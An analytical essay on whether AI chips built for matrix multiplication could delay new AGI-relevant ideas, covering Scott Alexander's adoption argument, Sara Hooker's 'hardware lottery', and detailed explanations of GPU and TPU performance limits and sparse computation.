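# Whether AI chips built for matrix multiplication could delay ideas needed for AGI

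## The claim that new ideas would spread quickly, and the hardware objection

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods can lead to it. Some think those methods lack a necessary technique that either nobody has found or nobody yet uses at scale. If so, the date of AGI depends on how long it takes to find the technique and how long laboratories then take to adopt it. Almost all large AI models run on chips best suited to matrix multiplication, so a technique that runs badly on those chips might go unused for years.

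The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the wait would be short. His May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to the common argument that large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) can never become AGI, so AGI needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore too far off to worry about. He grants the need for a new paradigm but disputes that this puts AGI too far off to worry about.

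As part of the reply, Alexander estimates how soon new ideas will be discovered using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The figures in the post fit a formula in which the chance of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t). The transformer, the network design underlying LLMs, dates from 2017, so T is nine, which gives even odds of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding times are sixteen years and a little over five. Alexander treats these times as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will soon contribute.

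Alexander also replies that laboratories would adopt a new paradigm quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. On this account, if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing to train models the size of a human brain. Laboratories hold back today, in Alexander's view, only because LLMs still improve with more computing. If that stopped, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, and then progress would resume where it left off.

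The list of landmark discoveries in Alexander's own post somewhat weakens this claim. It dates RLHF, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, to 2022, the year of ChatGPT. Some of the five years therefore went into developing another idea, and a new paradigm might also need additional ideas. The larger difficulty is that the computers now in place use chips that do some things much better than others.

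### Neural networks and the chips that run them

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training sets the weights. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, compares the usual training method, gradient descent, to a blindfolded hiker feeling for the bottom of a valley with baby steps. The training program nudges billions of weights, checks whether the answers improved, and repeats this for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model to answer a query, and the weights normally stay fixed during inference.

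Take a layer of 1,000 units that each receive the same 1,000 inputs. Unit i computes

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ,₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

and the whole layer needs a million multiplications. No unit has to wait for any other. Feed in many sets of inputs together, such as all the words of a document, and the calculation becomes a matrix multiplication: it combines two tables of numbers by many independent multiply-and-add steps.

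An ordinary processor (CPU) devotes much of its area to control logic and fast local memory so it can quickly run a sequence of varied instructions. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) explains that a graphics processing unit (GPU) instead has many lightweight arithmetic units and works on large batches of data at once. GPUs and other chips that do many simple arithmetic operations at once are called accelerators. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake says that matrix multiplication dominates AI computing. He lists GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and chips from Cerebras and Groq among the few designs that have won real deployment.

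The transformer suits chips built for matrix multiplication unusually well. Both of its main parts, the attention step that relates words to one another and the layers that follow it, consist largely of dense matrix operations, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) links this match to the design's dominance. The transformer went from paper to mass product in five years, which shows how fast an idea can spread when it fits the hardware but is little evidence that ideas that fit poorly would spread as quickly.

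### The hardware lottery

This problem is usually called the "hardware lottery", a term the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). It refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. More importantly here, a good idea can look like a failure because researchers tested it on hardware that didn't suit it.

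Hooker's main example is the deep neural network, which has many layers. Most of its parts existed long before it became popular. Hooker dates backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change, to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and its use with convolutional networks for images to 1989. Wide acceptance took about three more decades by her count. In the meantime researchers had CPUs, which are slow at large matrix multiplications because they move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. People who built specialised machines in the 1980s mostly designed them for logic programming, and the market for the few neural-network chips was too small to cover their cost. The solution came by accident in the 2000s, when researchers adopted GPUs from the video-game industry. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats;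 a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker attributes a large part of the delay to the hardware mismatch. But computers of every kind were far weaker in 1989 than in 2012, so even a perfectly suited chip from 1989 would have been far weaker than one from 2012. Large collections of labelled images also arrived late. The cat experiment isolates the mismatch better, since its two versions were only a year apart. It shows that the mismatch was enormous, but also that Google could get the result on unsuitable machines by using a great many of them.

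The example also casts doubt on Alexander's dates. The list dates deep learning to 2010, when the idea began to work. If we count from when its components were available, adoption took decades.

Hooker argues that specialised chips have made such episodes more likely because they make mainstream research cheaper and other research relatively more expensive. Her recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs acceptably on CPUs but very poorly on accelerators. She concedes that the thesis is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different machines, and says that the size of the risk depends on how far future methods will depart from deep networks. *The Giant Hippocampus* similarly says that the lottery influenced which ideas became cheap enough to explore, but did not prove that any rival to the transformer was superior.

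Her later work has moved toward software and the limits of scale. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and Hooker (2023) found that popular machine-learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when moved between types of chip. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that more training computing no longer reliably improves models, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters (Dubach, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*). BLOOM dates from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, so the comparison is better evidence that methods improved than that size stopped helping. In a 2026 talk, summarised in AI Engineer's *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), Hooker accepted that frontier models remain large. She made the narrower prediction that leading laboratories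 will not enlarge their models' initial training another fourfold under the current architecture, though a new architecture could change that.

Hooker now runs a company, Adaption Labs, that looks for such departures. It raised $50 million in February 2026 to build models that keep learning after training. Kahn reports that some of the company's methods adjust the main model's behaviour at inference without changing its weights, and that Hooker praises her co-founder for making GPUs "go extremely fast". So the person who coined the term "hardware lottery" still expects to find useful, unexplored methods that run on existing chips, though this is weak evidence about what AGI needs.

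### The objection, premise by premise

Applied to Alexander's claim, the hardware lottery yields an objection with five premises:

1. AGI needs an ingredient that today's leading models lack.
2. That ingredient suits accelerators badly, so that it needs many times more chip time on them than on hardware designed for it.
3. Nobody can cheaply rewrite it to suit accelerators without losing what makes it useful.
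4. Laboratories cannot make up the loss by using more of the chips they can already get.
5. Suitable chips would take years to arrive in quantity. (Hooker's figure in 2020 was two to three years to develop one.)

A long deployment requires all five premises to hold. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones above it, would give all five together about a 17% chance. These numbers only illustrate how quickly the combined probability falls, even when each step is plausible. The objection is most vulnerable in the middle of the list. An idea that is awkward for a GPU in its original form may become acceptable after a clever reformulation, or it may stay awkward but be so valuable that a laboratory pays the extra cost of running it.

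"Delay" can mean two things in this argument. Recognition delay is time lost because an idea tests poorly on unsuitable hardware, so nobody knows it deserves a larger trial. Deployment delay is the time between people recognising that an idea is good and a laboratory running it at full scale. The delay for deep networks was mostly recognition delay, because companies adopted them quickly once GPUs showed how well they worked. The transformer's five years were almost entirely deployment delay.

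Recognition delay requires fewer things to go wrong. It can happen even when a fast version of the method is possible but nobody has written it, and even when a laboratory could afford to run the slow version but has been given no reason to. This is a weakness in Alexander's picture of laboratories trying out existing proposals. An idea that ran twenty times slower than its rivals in a student's experiments may have only a small test and a mediocre score to support it, and a laboratory choosing among dozens of proposals would have little reason to pick it.

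Small experiments, however, are cheap. If an experiment costs $5,000 with a method that suits the chips, one with a method that runs twenty times slower would cost $100,000, which a large company could easily afford but a student could not. The same slowdown would turn a $500 million training run into a $10 billion one. A method whose advantage shows up in small experiments can therefore attract attention even if it suits the chips poorly, and the methods at serious risk of being overlooked are those whose advantage appears only at large scale.

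### Whether an ingredient is missing at all

The best-known people who think AI is missing an ingredient disagree about what it is. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional network, considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up called AMI. A world model learns to predict how the physical world will respond to actions. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs perform very well in programming and mathematics but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. His evidence was that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself under all conditions.

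Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants AI to use symbol manipulation, in which a program stores, retrieves and compares explicit facts and rules. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%. Alexander's figures at the time were 60% and 34%. Marcus noted that LeCun agreed with him that scale alone would probably not be enough.

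The hardware objection seems to apply better to Marcus's symbolic proposal than to LeCun's world models. Alexander describes LeCun as expecting the first AGIs to fall within deep learning, and a world model made of deep networks would presumably rely on matrix multiplication as heavily as an LLM does, so it seems doubtful that AI chips would suit it poorly. Even for Marcus's proposal, though, Dubach points out that laboratories already attach symbolic tools such as Python interpreters to their models and run those parts on CPUs.

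Models have also changed since 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, and 99% with a different software harness around the model. It beat human performance on 96% of the levels. The test's organisers found that it wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment as it worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. Marcus rejects the claim by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the model amounts to AGI, and expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

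If symbolic world models were a missing ingredient, a leading laboratory added at least some of that ingredient to its product without waiting for a new kind of chip. The remaining case for a missing ingredient rests more on physical understanding, open-ended work and learning after training than on formal reasoning. This case is narrower than the one Marcus made in 2022, but it could still be right.

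### One platform for everyone

Chip designers also take the worry seriously. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, restate it on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. They write that researchers now habitually recast problems as chains of matrix multiplications, because anything in that form immediately benefits from decades of work on compilers and chips. They add that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can take that form. The habit also reinforces itself, because other kinds of hardware go unused for lack of support, and without users they don't gain that support.

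They also fairly present the opposing view that deep learning earned its position. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end, and deep networks have done so. On this view, if everyone works on one kind of machine, each improvement to it helps everyone, and new ideas compete on more equal terms than they would across a dozen incompatible chips. An idea's success would then depend little, if at all, on luck with hardware.

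This reply is persuasive for ideas that can be expressed as matrix multiplications. It strengthens Alexander's claim about those ideas, because the chips, compilers and engineers they need are already available. It doesn't apply to ideas that are hard to express that way. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg fear that a shared platform would make such ideas harder to notice, since the field would discover that it needed other hardware only when the need arose. They don't name an idea that became harder to notice for this reason and would have led toward AGI, so their post establishes that there is a risk but not how large it is.

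They do give a reason why exploring unusual methods might be worthwhile. Hardware became about 30,000 times faster between the 1980s and 2020, and by their account a single algorithm for finding similar items in a large collection, the k-d tree, brought a comparable speed-up. Gains that large would support their case and also weaken the hardware objection to quick adoption, because a method thousands of times more efficient could run a hundred times slower on unsuitable chips and still be much faster than existing methods.

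They recommend keeping the successful accelerators but making them more general and easier to program, much as Nvidia opened its graphics chips to scientific computing before anyone knew that neural networks would need them. Their proposed test for whether a chip has become too specialised is whether it can adapt to run new approaches as they emerge.

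## Why AI chips run some computations far faster than others

The hardware objection holds only if a missing ingredient would run many times slower on accelerators than on chips designed for it. How plausible that is depends on why accelerators are fast, and much of their speed comes from reading from memory less often. The memory cells that hold a model's numbers take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while transistors switch in under one nanosecond, according to the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. A chip that fetched new numbers for every multiplication would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting. Matrix multiplication is one of the few computations in which a chip can fetch a number once and use it hundreds of times.

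### How an accelerator multiplies matrices

Suppose a GPU has to multiply two tables, A and B, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Each number in the answer combines one row of A with one column of B, which takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The answer has 67 million numbers, and if the GPU fetched a row and a column from memory separately for each one, it would need data faster than the memory could supply it.

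GPUs avoid this by cutting the answer into rectangular tiles. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The GPU assigns each tile of the answer to one of its multiprocessors, the blocks of circuitry that do the work. A data-centre GPU has more than a hundred.
2. The multiprocessor copies a small tile of A and a small tile of B from main memory into fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits.
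3. It multiplies the two tiles and adds the result to a running total.
4. It moves along A's rows and down B's columns to the next pair of tiles, and repeats until it reaches the end.
5. It writes the finished tile of the answer back to main memory.

The saving comes from the third step. With square tiles K numbers wide, the chip uses every number it loads K times, so it needs only 1/K as many trips to main memory (Davis, 2025, *High Performance Matrix Multiplication*). Larger tiles save more trips, but they have to fit in the fast memory, which is small.

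AI chips multiply matrices in dedicated circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A single instruction makes a tensor core multiply whole blocks of numbers, so the chip uses little time or energy handling instructions. Work that doesn't take the form of matrix blocks goes to the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of adding two tables number by number, which can't use the tensor cores even though it is about as regular as a computation can be.

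Google's TPU does the same job with a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add circuits through which numbers move in step. Chao and Saeta (2019), in *Cloud TPU*, describe a three-by-three example. Each cell holds one weight. On every clock tick, inputs move one cell across the grid, and each cell multiplies its new input by its weight, adds the product to a partial sum from the neighbouring cell, and passes the new sum on. The first finished sum leaves the grid after three ticks, and more follow on each later tick. The real array is 128 by 128 cells, so it does 16,384 multiply-adds per tick and uses each number 128 times on its way through. Chao and Saeta add that conventional processors use most of the energy of a matrix multiplication for control logic and for moving data over short distances. A systolic array spreads that overhead over many more multiplications.

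A grid like this works well only when the matrices are large enough to fill it. A recent TPU has a 256 by 256 array, which can do four times as much per clock cycle as a 128 by 128 one. But *How to Think About TPUs* (2025), a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that matrices must also be twice as wide to fill the larger array.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

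Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a computation does per byte of data it moves to or from memory. It gives a simple upper limit on speed, known as the roofline rule, which OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* writes in one line:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes 2n³ operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. The chip reads two tables and writes one, which makes 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes if each number is stored in two bytes. The intensity is therefore n/3 operations per byte, or about 2,730 for tables of 8,192 by 8,192.

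Multiplying an n by n table by a single list of n numbers takes 2n² operations, but the table alone occupies 2n² bytes, so the intensity is about 1. A larger table doesn't raise the intensity, because the chip still uses each weight in the table only once.

NVIDIA lists a peak of 4,000 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes per second for its current Rubin GPU. A computation therefore needs about 208 operations per byte (4,000 / 19.2) to keep the matrix units busy. The large matrix multiplication does thirteen times that many. Multiplying the table by a list can reach at most 19.2 trillion operations per second, or about 0.5% of the peak.

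That is a serious problem for chatbots, because an LLM writes its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each word requires multiplying the model's weight tables by a single list of numbers. The standard remedy is batching, in which the chip fetches the weights once and applies them to many inputs. With B inputs, the chip does B times as many operations but moves hardly any more bytes, so the intensity is roughly B as long as B is much smaller than n.

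For an 8,192 by 8,192 table on Rubin, fetching the weights takes about 7 microseconds, and the arithmetic for one input takes 0.03 microseconds. A batch of 200 inputs takes about 7.3 microseconds, so the other 199 add little time. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, gives the batch size needed for full speed as about 240 on one TPU and about 300 on Nvidia's H100. Training easily fills such batches because all the words of the training documents are available in advance.

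Batching works only if the inputs use the same weights. In another case in the textbook, every input has its own matrix, so the number of bytes grows as fast as the number of operations and the intensity stays at 1 or 2 whatever the batch size. A model that changed its weights separately for each user would run into this limit.

The TPU's on-chip memory is about 22 times as fast as its main memory, so a computation that reads its data from on-chip memory needs only 10 to 20 operations per byte to run at full speed. A method that reuses little data can therefore still run well if everything it needs fits on the chip, but often it doesn't fit.

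### Delays that the roofline rule leaves out

The roofline is an upper limit, and programs can fall far below it. Nvidia gives the example of a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity is high, at 1,000 operations per byte, but it leaves nearly all of the chip idle. GPUs are fast because they keep many thousands of threads going and switch to another whenever one is waiting for data. The main difficulty for recurrent methods is that each step needs the result of the one before, which leaves the GPU with little to switch to.

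Scattered data also slows programs down, because it wastes memory bandwidth. When neighbouring threads need neighbouring numbers, the GPU combines their reads into one request, as Davis describes. If each number sits in a different part of memory, the chip has to fetch a whole block for each one and throw most of it away. With blocks of 32 bytes and numbers of two bytes, a program that needs one number from each block uses only a sixteenth of the data it fetches. Sparse methods and programs that follow links between stored facts often read memory this way.

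Branching wastes a chip's arithmetic units. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that share their instructions. If the threads in a group take different paths at an "if", the group runs both paths in turn, and some of its units do no useful work on each. TPUs are even less flexible, because one small control unit directs thousands of arithmetic circuits. *How to Think About TPUs* says this arrangement makes TPUs efficient but limits computations whose steps depend on the data.

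A program for an accelerator consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, and launching each kernel also takes time, typically a few microseconds. Rubin's matrix units could do 20 billion operations in five microseconds, so a method made of thousands of tiny kernels may spend most of its time launching them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, Rubin reduces a related delay by letting a kernel begin on parts of the previous kernel's output as they become ready, whereas the previous generation could make it wait for the whole output.

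Even ordinary matrix operations run slower when their dimensions don't match the chip. In one of Nvidia's examples, a matrix slightly too wide for the GPU's tiles needs only 0.39% more arithmetic than one that fits, but the GPU does 50% more because it has to process two extra tiles that are almost empty. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an otherwise conventional transformer, splits its attention step into pieces 64 numbers wide. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* says that this width is standard for models designed for GPUs but a mismatch for TPUs. Google has an interest in explaining away poor TPU results, but the mismatch is real. So when a new method runs slowly in its first test, the cause may be a badly chosen dimension that its inventor could change, though it takes someone who knows the chip well to distinguish this from a deep incompatibility.

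### Amdahl's law and the parts that aren't matrix multiplication

Speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Amdahl's law makes this exact. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If matrix multiplication takes 90% of the time, even infinitely fast matrix units can make the program only ten times faster. A 2020 presentation by NVIDIA shows a milder case, in which tensor cores made a network's heaviest layers six times faster and the whole network less than twice as fast. By the formula, those layers must have taken less than 60% of the original time.

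The law now applies to transformers too. Attention compares words by matrix multiplication, then uses exponentials to turn the scores into proportions. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, analysed this step on Nvidia's B200, where each multiprocessor can do 8,192 matrix operations per tick but only 16 exponentials. On a typical tile, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take as long as the matrix operations. The previous generation was equally fast at exponentials but half as fast at matrix operations, so the problem came from speeding up only the matrix operations.

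They solved this by calculating some of the exponentials with short polynomials on general-purpose units that would otherwise have been underused, and overlapping the rest with matrix work. Their kernel reached 71% of the chip's peak and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as the version in Nvidia's own library. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, applied the same method to other functions in LLMs and sped up whole training steps by 0.3% to 8%. Gains of that size suggest that, outside attention, these functions take up a modest share of training time.

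Nvidia then doubled the rate of exponentials on the B300 and raised the peak rate of its 4-bit matrix arithmetic by 50%. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found that attention did not speed up by 50%, because other steps, such as finding the largest score, took up a larger share of the time. In one test on long texts, the B300 was slightly slower than its predecessor, at 2,945 trillion operations per second against 2,998, though the B300 tested had slightly fewer multiprocessors.

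If even a small part of an unusual method can't use the matrix units, it may slow the method down much more than its size suggests. But chip makers have a commercial reason to improve the chip's other units, because transformers need them too.

### Whether the chips are becoming more specialised

If accelerators were sacrificing all other kinds of computation for matrix multiplication, the hardware objection would get stronger with each generation. As one check, the table compares the peak rates of the matrix units and general-purpose units in Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs, in trillions of operations per second.

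| GPU | Matrix units, 16-bit | General-purpose units, 32-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 15.7 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 19.5 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 67 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | about 70 | about 32 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 130 | 31 |

The general-purpose figures for the two oldest chips come from the core counts and clock speeds in *H100 white paper*, a web page that compares early generations. The H100's matrix figure is half the one on NVIDIA's datasheet, because NVIDIA's number is for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The B200's general-purpose figure is an estimate based on 148 multiprocessors with 128 units each, running at 1.85 gigahertz.

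By this measure, specialisation roughly quadrupled in nine years. The increase came in two jumps, and the ratio did not rise between the B200 and Rubin. Zadouri and colleagues see a general trend behind the imbalance, in which designers with limited power and silicon get the most from enlarging the most important component, usually the matrix unit.

The speed ratio between matrix units and general-purpose units depends heavily on number format. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so designers have built matrix units that use ever shorter numbers. The H100's ratio is 30 with 8-bit numbers, and Rubin's is about 270 with 4-bit numbers. Most of the recent specialisation is therefore in low-precision arithmetic, which would not help a method that multiplies matrices but needs accurate numbers. These ratios can also exaggerate the gap, because general-purpose units can use shorter numbers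 too. On the H100 they run twice as fast at 16 bits, which cuts the ratio from 15 to about 7.

The evidence from Rubin is mixed. It has almost twice the general-purpose throughput of the B200 and computes 16-bit exponentials four times as fast. But exponentials were a bottleneck for transformers, so this improvement mainly shows that Nvidia responds to the needs of its existing customers. Performance has fallen for formats that fewer customers use. Rubin does 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's rate, so a method built around 8-bit integers would run more slowly on Rubin.

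Memory bandwidth has grown more than general-purpose arithmetic throughput. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit matrix throughput grew 32-fold, bandwidth 21-fold and general-purpose throughput about eightfold. The number of operations per byte needed to keep the 16-bit matrix units busy rose from 139 on the V100 to about 295 on the H100, then fell to 208 on Rubin. A method limited mainly by memory bandwidth has sped up almost as much as 16-bit matrix multiplication, though it started from a much lower speed.

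### What an idea loses without the matrix units

On Rubin, an operation on the general-purpose units takes about 31 times as much chip time as a 16-bit operation on the matrix units, and about 270 times as much as a 4-bit one. These ratios compare peak rates, and the gap would be wider for a computation that also reads memory irregularly or runs in small steps that each depend on earlier ones.

The slowdown factor compares the same idea on two kinds of hardware, so neither number measures it. Even a chip designed for the idea might run it far more slowly than Rubin multiplies matrices. If the idea requires fetching a lot of data and using each number once, memory will limit its speed on almost any chip, and new hardware could speed it up by far less than 31-fold. The ratio is more relevant to recognition delay, because researchers compare the idea with transformers running on the same chips.

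Most methods could run at least some of their operations on matrix units. Suppose a method must run 1% of its operations on Rubin's general-purpose units and can run the rest on the matrix units at 16 bits, and the two kinds of unit don't run at the same time. The method then takes 0.99 + 0.01 × 31, or 1.3, times as long as it would if everything ran on the matrix units. If 10% of the operations must run on the general-purpose units, it takes four times as long.

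## Sparse computation

A network is sparse if most of its values are zero or most of its parts are inactive, so a program could skip most of the arithmetic. But the skipped arithmetic is the kind an accelerator does most efficiently, and the remaining arithmetic often can't use the chip's matrix units.

The zeros can be in the weights or in the activations, which are the outputs of the network's neurons. Zeros in the weights usually come from pruning, which means setting a model's least important weights to zero. These zeros stay in place once training ends, so a developer can rearrange the tables in advance. The positions of zeros in the activations change with every word, so the program has to find them as it runs.

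Sparse weights also differ in where the zeros fall. In unstructured sparsity they can fall anywhere. Block sparsity removes whole rectangles of weights, such as 64 by 64 blocks. In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four neighbouring weights are non-zero, and recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for this pattern.

### Why skipping zeros can take longer

Suppose a program has to multiply this table by a list of four numbers, x₁ to x₄:

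```
0  3  0  0
0  0  0  7
2  0  5  0
0  0  0  0
```

Ordinary multiplication takes 16 multiply-adds, 12 of them with zeros. A program that skips the zeros needs only four, but it has to know where the other values are. A common format, compressed sparse row, stores three lists:

- the values: 3, 7, 2, 5
- their columns: 2, 4, 1, 3
- where each row begins in those lists, and where the last one ends: 1, 2, 3, 5, 5

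That makes 13 numbers, hardly fewer than the original 16. The program reads a column number for each product, then uses it to fetch an entry of x. It can't start the fetch until it has read the column number, and the entries it needs are scattered. If a GPU gives each row to one thread, the threads have 1, 1, 2 and 0 products to compute, so the group takes two steps and wastes half its capacity. A matrix unit can process a small block like this, zeros included, in one instruction.

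Large tables have the same problems. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (Scheffler, 2026) reports that sparse and irregular computations keep less than 10% of the arithmetic units busy on ordinary CPUs and GPUs. The general-purpose units are also slower than the matrix units. When arithmetic limits speed, a program running on the general-purpose units must skip 93% of the multiplications on an H100, or 97% on Rubin, to match dense multiplication on the matrix units, even if finding the non-zero values takes no time.

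### Pruning half of the weights

Pruned LLMs are far less sparse than that. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares pruning methods by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.47 before pruning. The better of two methods raised this to 6.88 when it removed half of the weights, and to 68.8 when it removed 70%.

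One study found that at about 50% sparsity, no earlier GPU kernel for unstructured sparsity could beat dense multiplication. When half of the weights are removed, storing the positions of the remaining weights can take as much memory as storing the weights themselves, which cancels the saving. More compact encodings exist, but the GPU's slower general-purpose units have to decode them.

The 2:4 pattern avoids this problem because two bits are enough to give a value's position within its group of four, and the GPU's special circuits nearly double the speed. But developers must delete useful weights wherever a group contains more than two. Pruning the same Llama model to the 2:4 pattern raised its perplexity to 11.3.

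Lu and colleagues designed a format that keeps all the weights left by unrestricted pruning but stores most of them in 2:4 form. If zeros fall at random, about 19% of the non-zero weights don't fit because their group already has two others. The format moves nearly all of these into empty places in other groups and records each move as a pair of short distances from the previous move. The rest, fewer than 1%, go into an ordinary sparse list. The general-purpose units decode the moves for one tile while the matrix units multiply another.

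The resulting kernel was faster than dense multiplication on an H100 and up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, a leading earlier kernel. In complete runs of a 30-billion-parameter model, it produced up to 26% more text per second than SpInfer. When memory limits the speed, even a perfect kernel could be only about 1.6 times as fast as dense multiplication, because the format takes, by a rough count, a little over 60% of the space of the dense table. The gain also applies only when the model generates text for a small batch of users (16 or 32 in the kernel tests). The kernel is slower than dense multiplication when the model processes a long prompt, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training also does.

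### Removing weights in blocks

If the non-zero weights come in blocks, a program can store one position per block and multiply each block on the matrix units. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (Xia, Lion and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The paper's layers add a sparse matrix to a low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. The test layer replaced a dense 2,048 by 5,632 matrix. Its thin matrices had an inner dimension of 307, and about 5% of the entries in its sparse matrix were non-zero.

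When those 5% were scattered freely, the layer took less than half the memory of the dense one but ran 37.3 times slower. This test used a standard routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the storage figures imply that the routine stored eight bytes of position data for each two-byte weight. With blocks and a custom kernel, the layer was faster than the dense one: 1.49 times with 16-by-16 blocks, 1.87 times with 32-by-32 blocks, and 2.33 times with 64-by-64 blocks.

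A density of 5% seems to promise a 20-fold gain, but the low-rank part also takes work. For each input, the multiplications are:

- dense layer: 2,048 × 5,632 = 11.5 million
- low-rank part: 307 × (2,048 + 5,632) = 2.4 million
- sparse part: 5% of 11.5 million = 0.6 million

The ideal speed-up is therefore about 3.9, and the largest blocks achieved 59% of it. If the low-rank part ran as efficiently as the dense layer, the sparse part took about 4.5 times as long as it would have at that efficiency when the blocks were largest, and about nine times as long when they were smallest. PyTorch's own block routine was slower than dense multiplication at all three sizes, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that blocks don't help.

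Larger blocks run faster but leave less choice about which weights to keep. Xia and colleagues compressed a model of about 1 billion parameters to half its size, using a sparse part and a low-rank part. Scattered weights gave a perplexity of 14.1 (lower is better), blocks of 16 by 16 learned during training gave 17.0, and the low-rank part alone gave 17.9. Blocks of 64 by 64, the fastest size on GPUs, did about as well as the low-rank part alone, so the sparse part added almost nothing at that size. Larger models tolerated larger blocks, which suggests this trade-off may improve with scale.

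### Skipping inactive neurons

Activations can be far sparser than weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia, March 2026) focuses on the feedforward layers, which process each word separately after the attention step. Each layer has three weight tables, called gate, up and down. The gate table turns the 2,048 numbers that represent a word into 5,632, one for each neuron, and a simple function sets the negative ones to zero. The up table produces another 5,632 numbers, which the layer multiplies by the gate values one by one. The down table turns the result back into 2,048 numbers. If a neuron's gate value is zero, the program can skip that neuron's column in the up table and its row in the down table.

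In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons were active. A small penalty on activations during training cut this to 29, so more than 99% were inactive. Average accuracy on seven tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. Prediction error rose by about 2%, which Cetin and colleagues call negligible, although reducing error by that much can take a good deal of extra training.

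An older format, ELLPACK, packs the non-zero values of each row at the front. A kernel can't do this during a tiled multiplication, because different multiprocessors compute different parts of a row and none of them has the count for the whole row. It has to write the full table to main memory, zeros included, and leave the packing to another kernel. The new format, TwELL (tile-wise ELLPACK), packs each tile separately. When a multiprocessor finishes a tile 256 neurons wide, it writes the active ones into 32 slots, one for the count and 31 for values and their positions. The tile is still in fast memory, so only the packed version goes to main memory. A second kernel then fetches only the columns and rows for each word's active neurons. For training, a variant stores most words compactly and keeps a dense table for the few that activate unusually many neurons.

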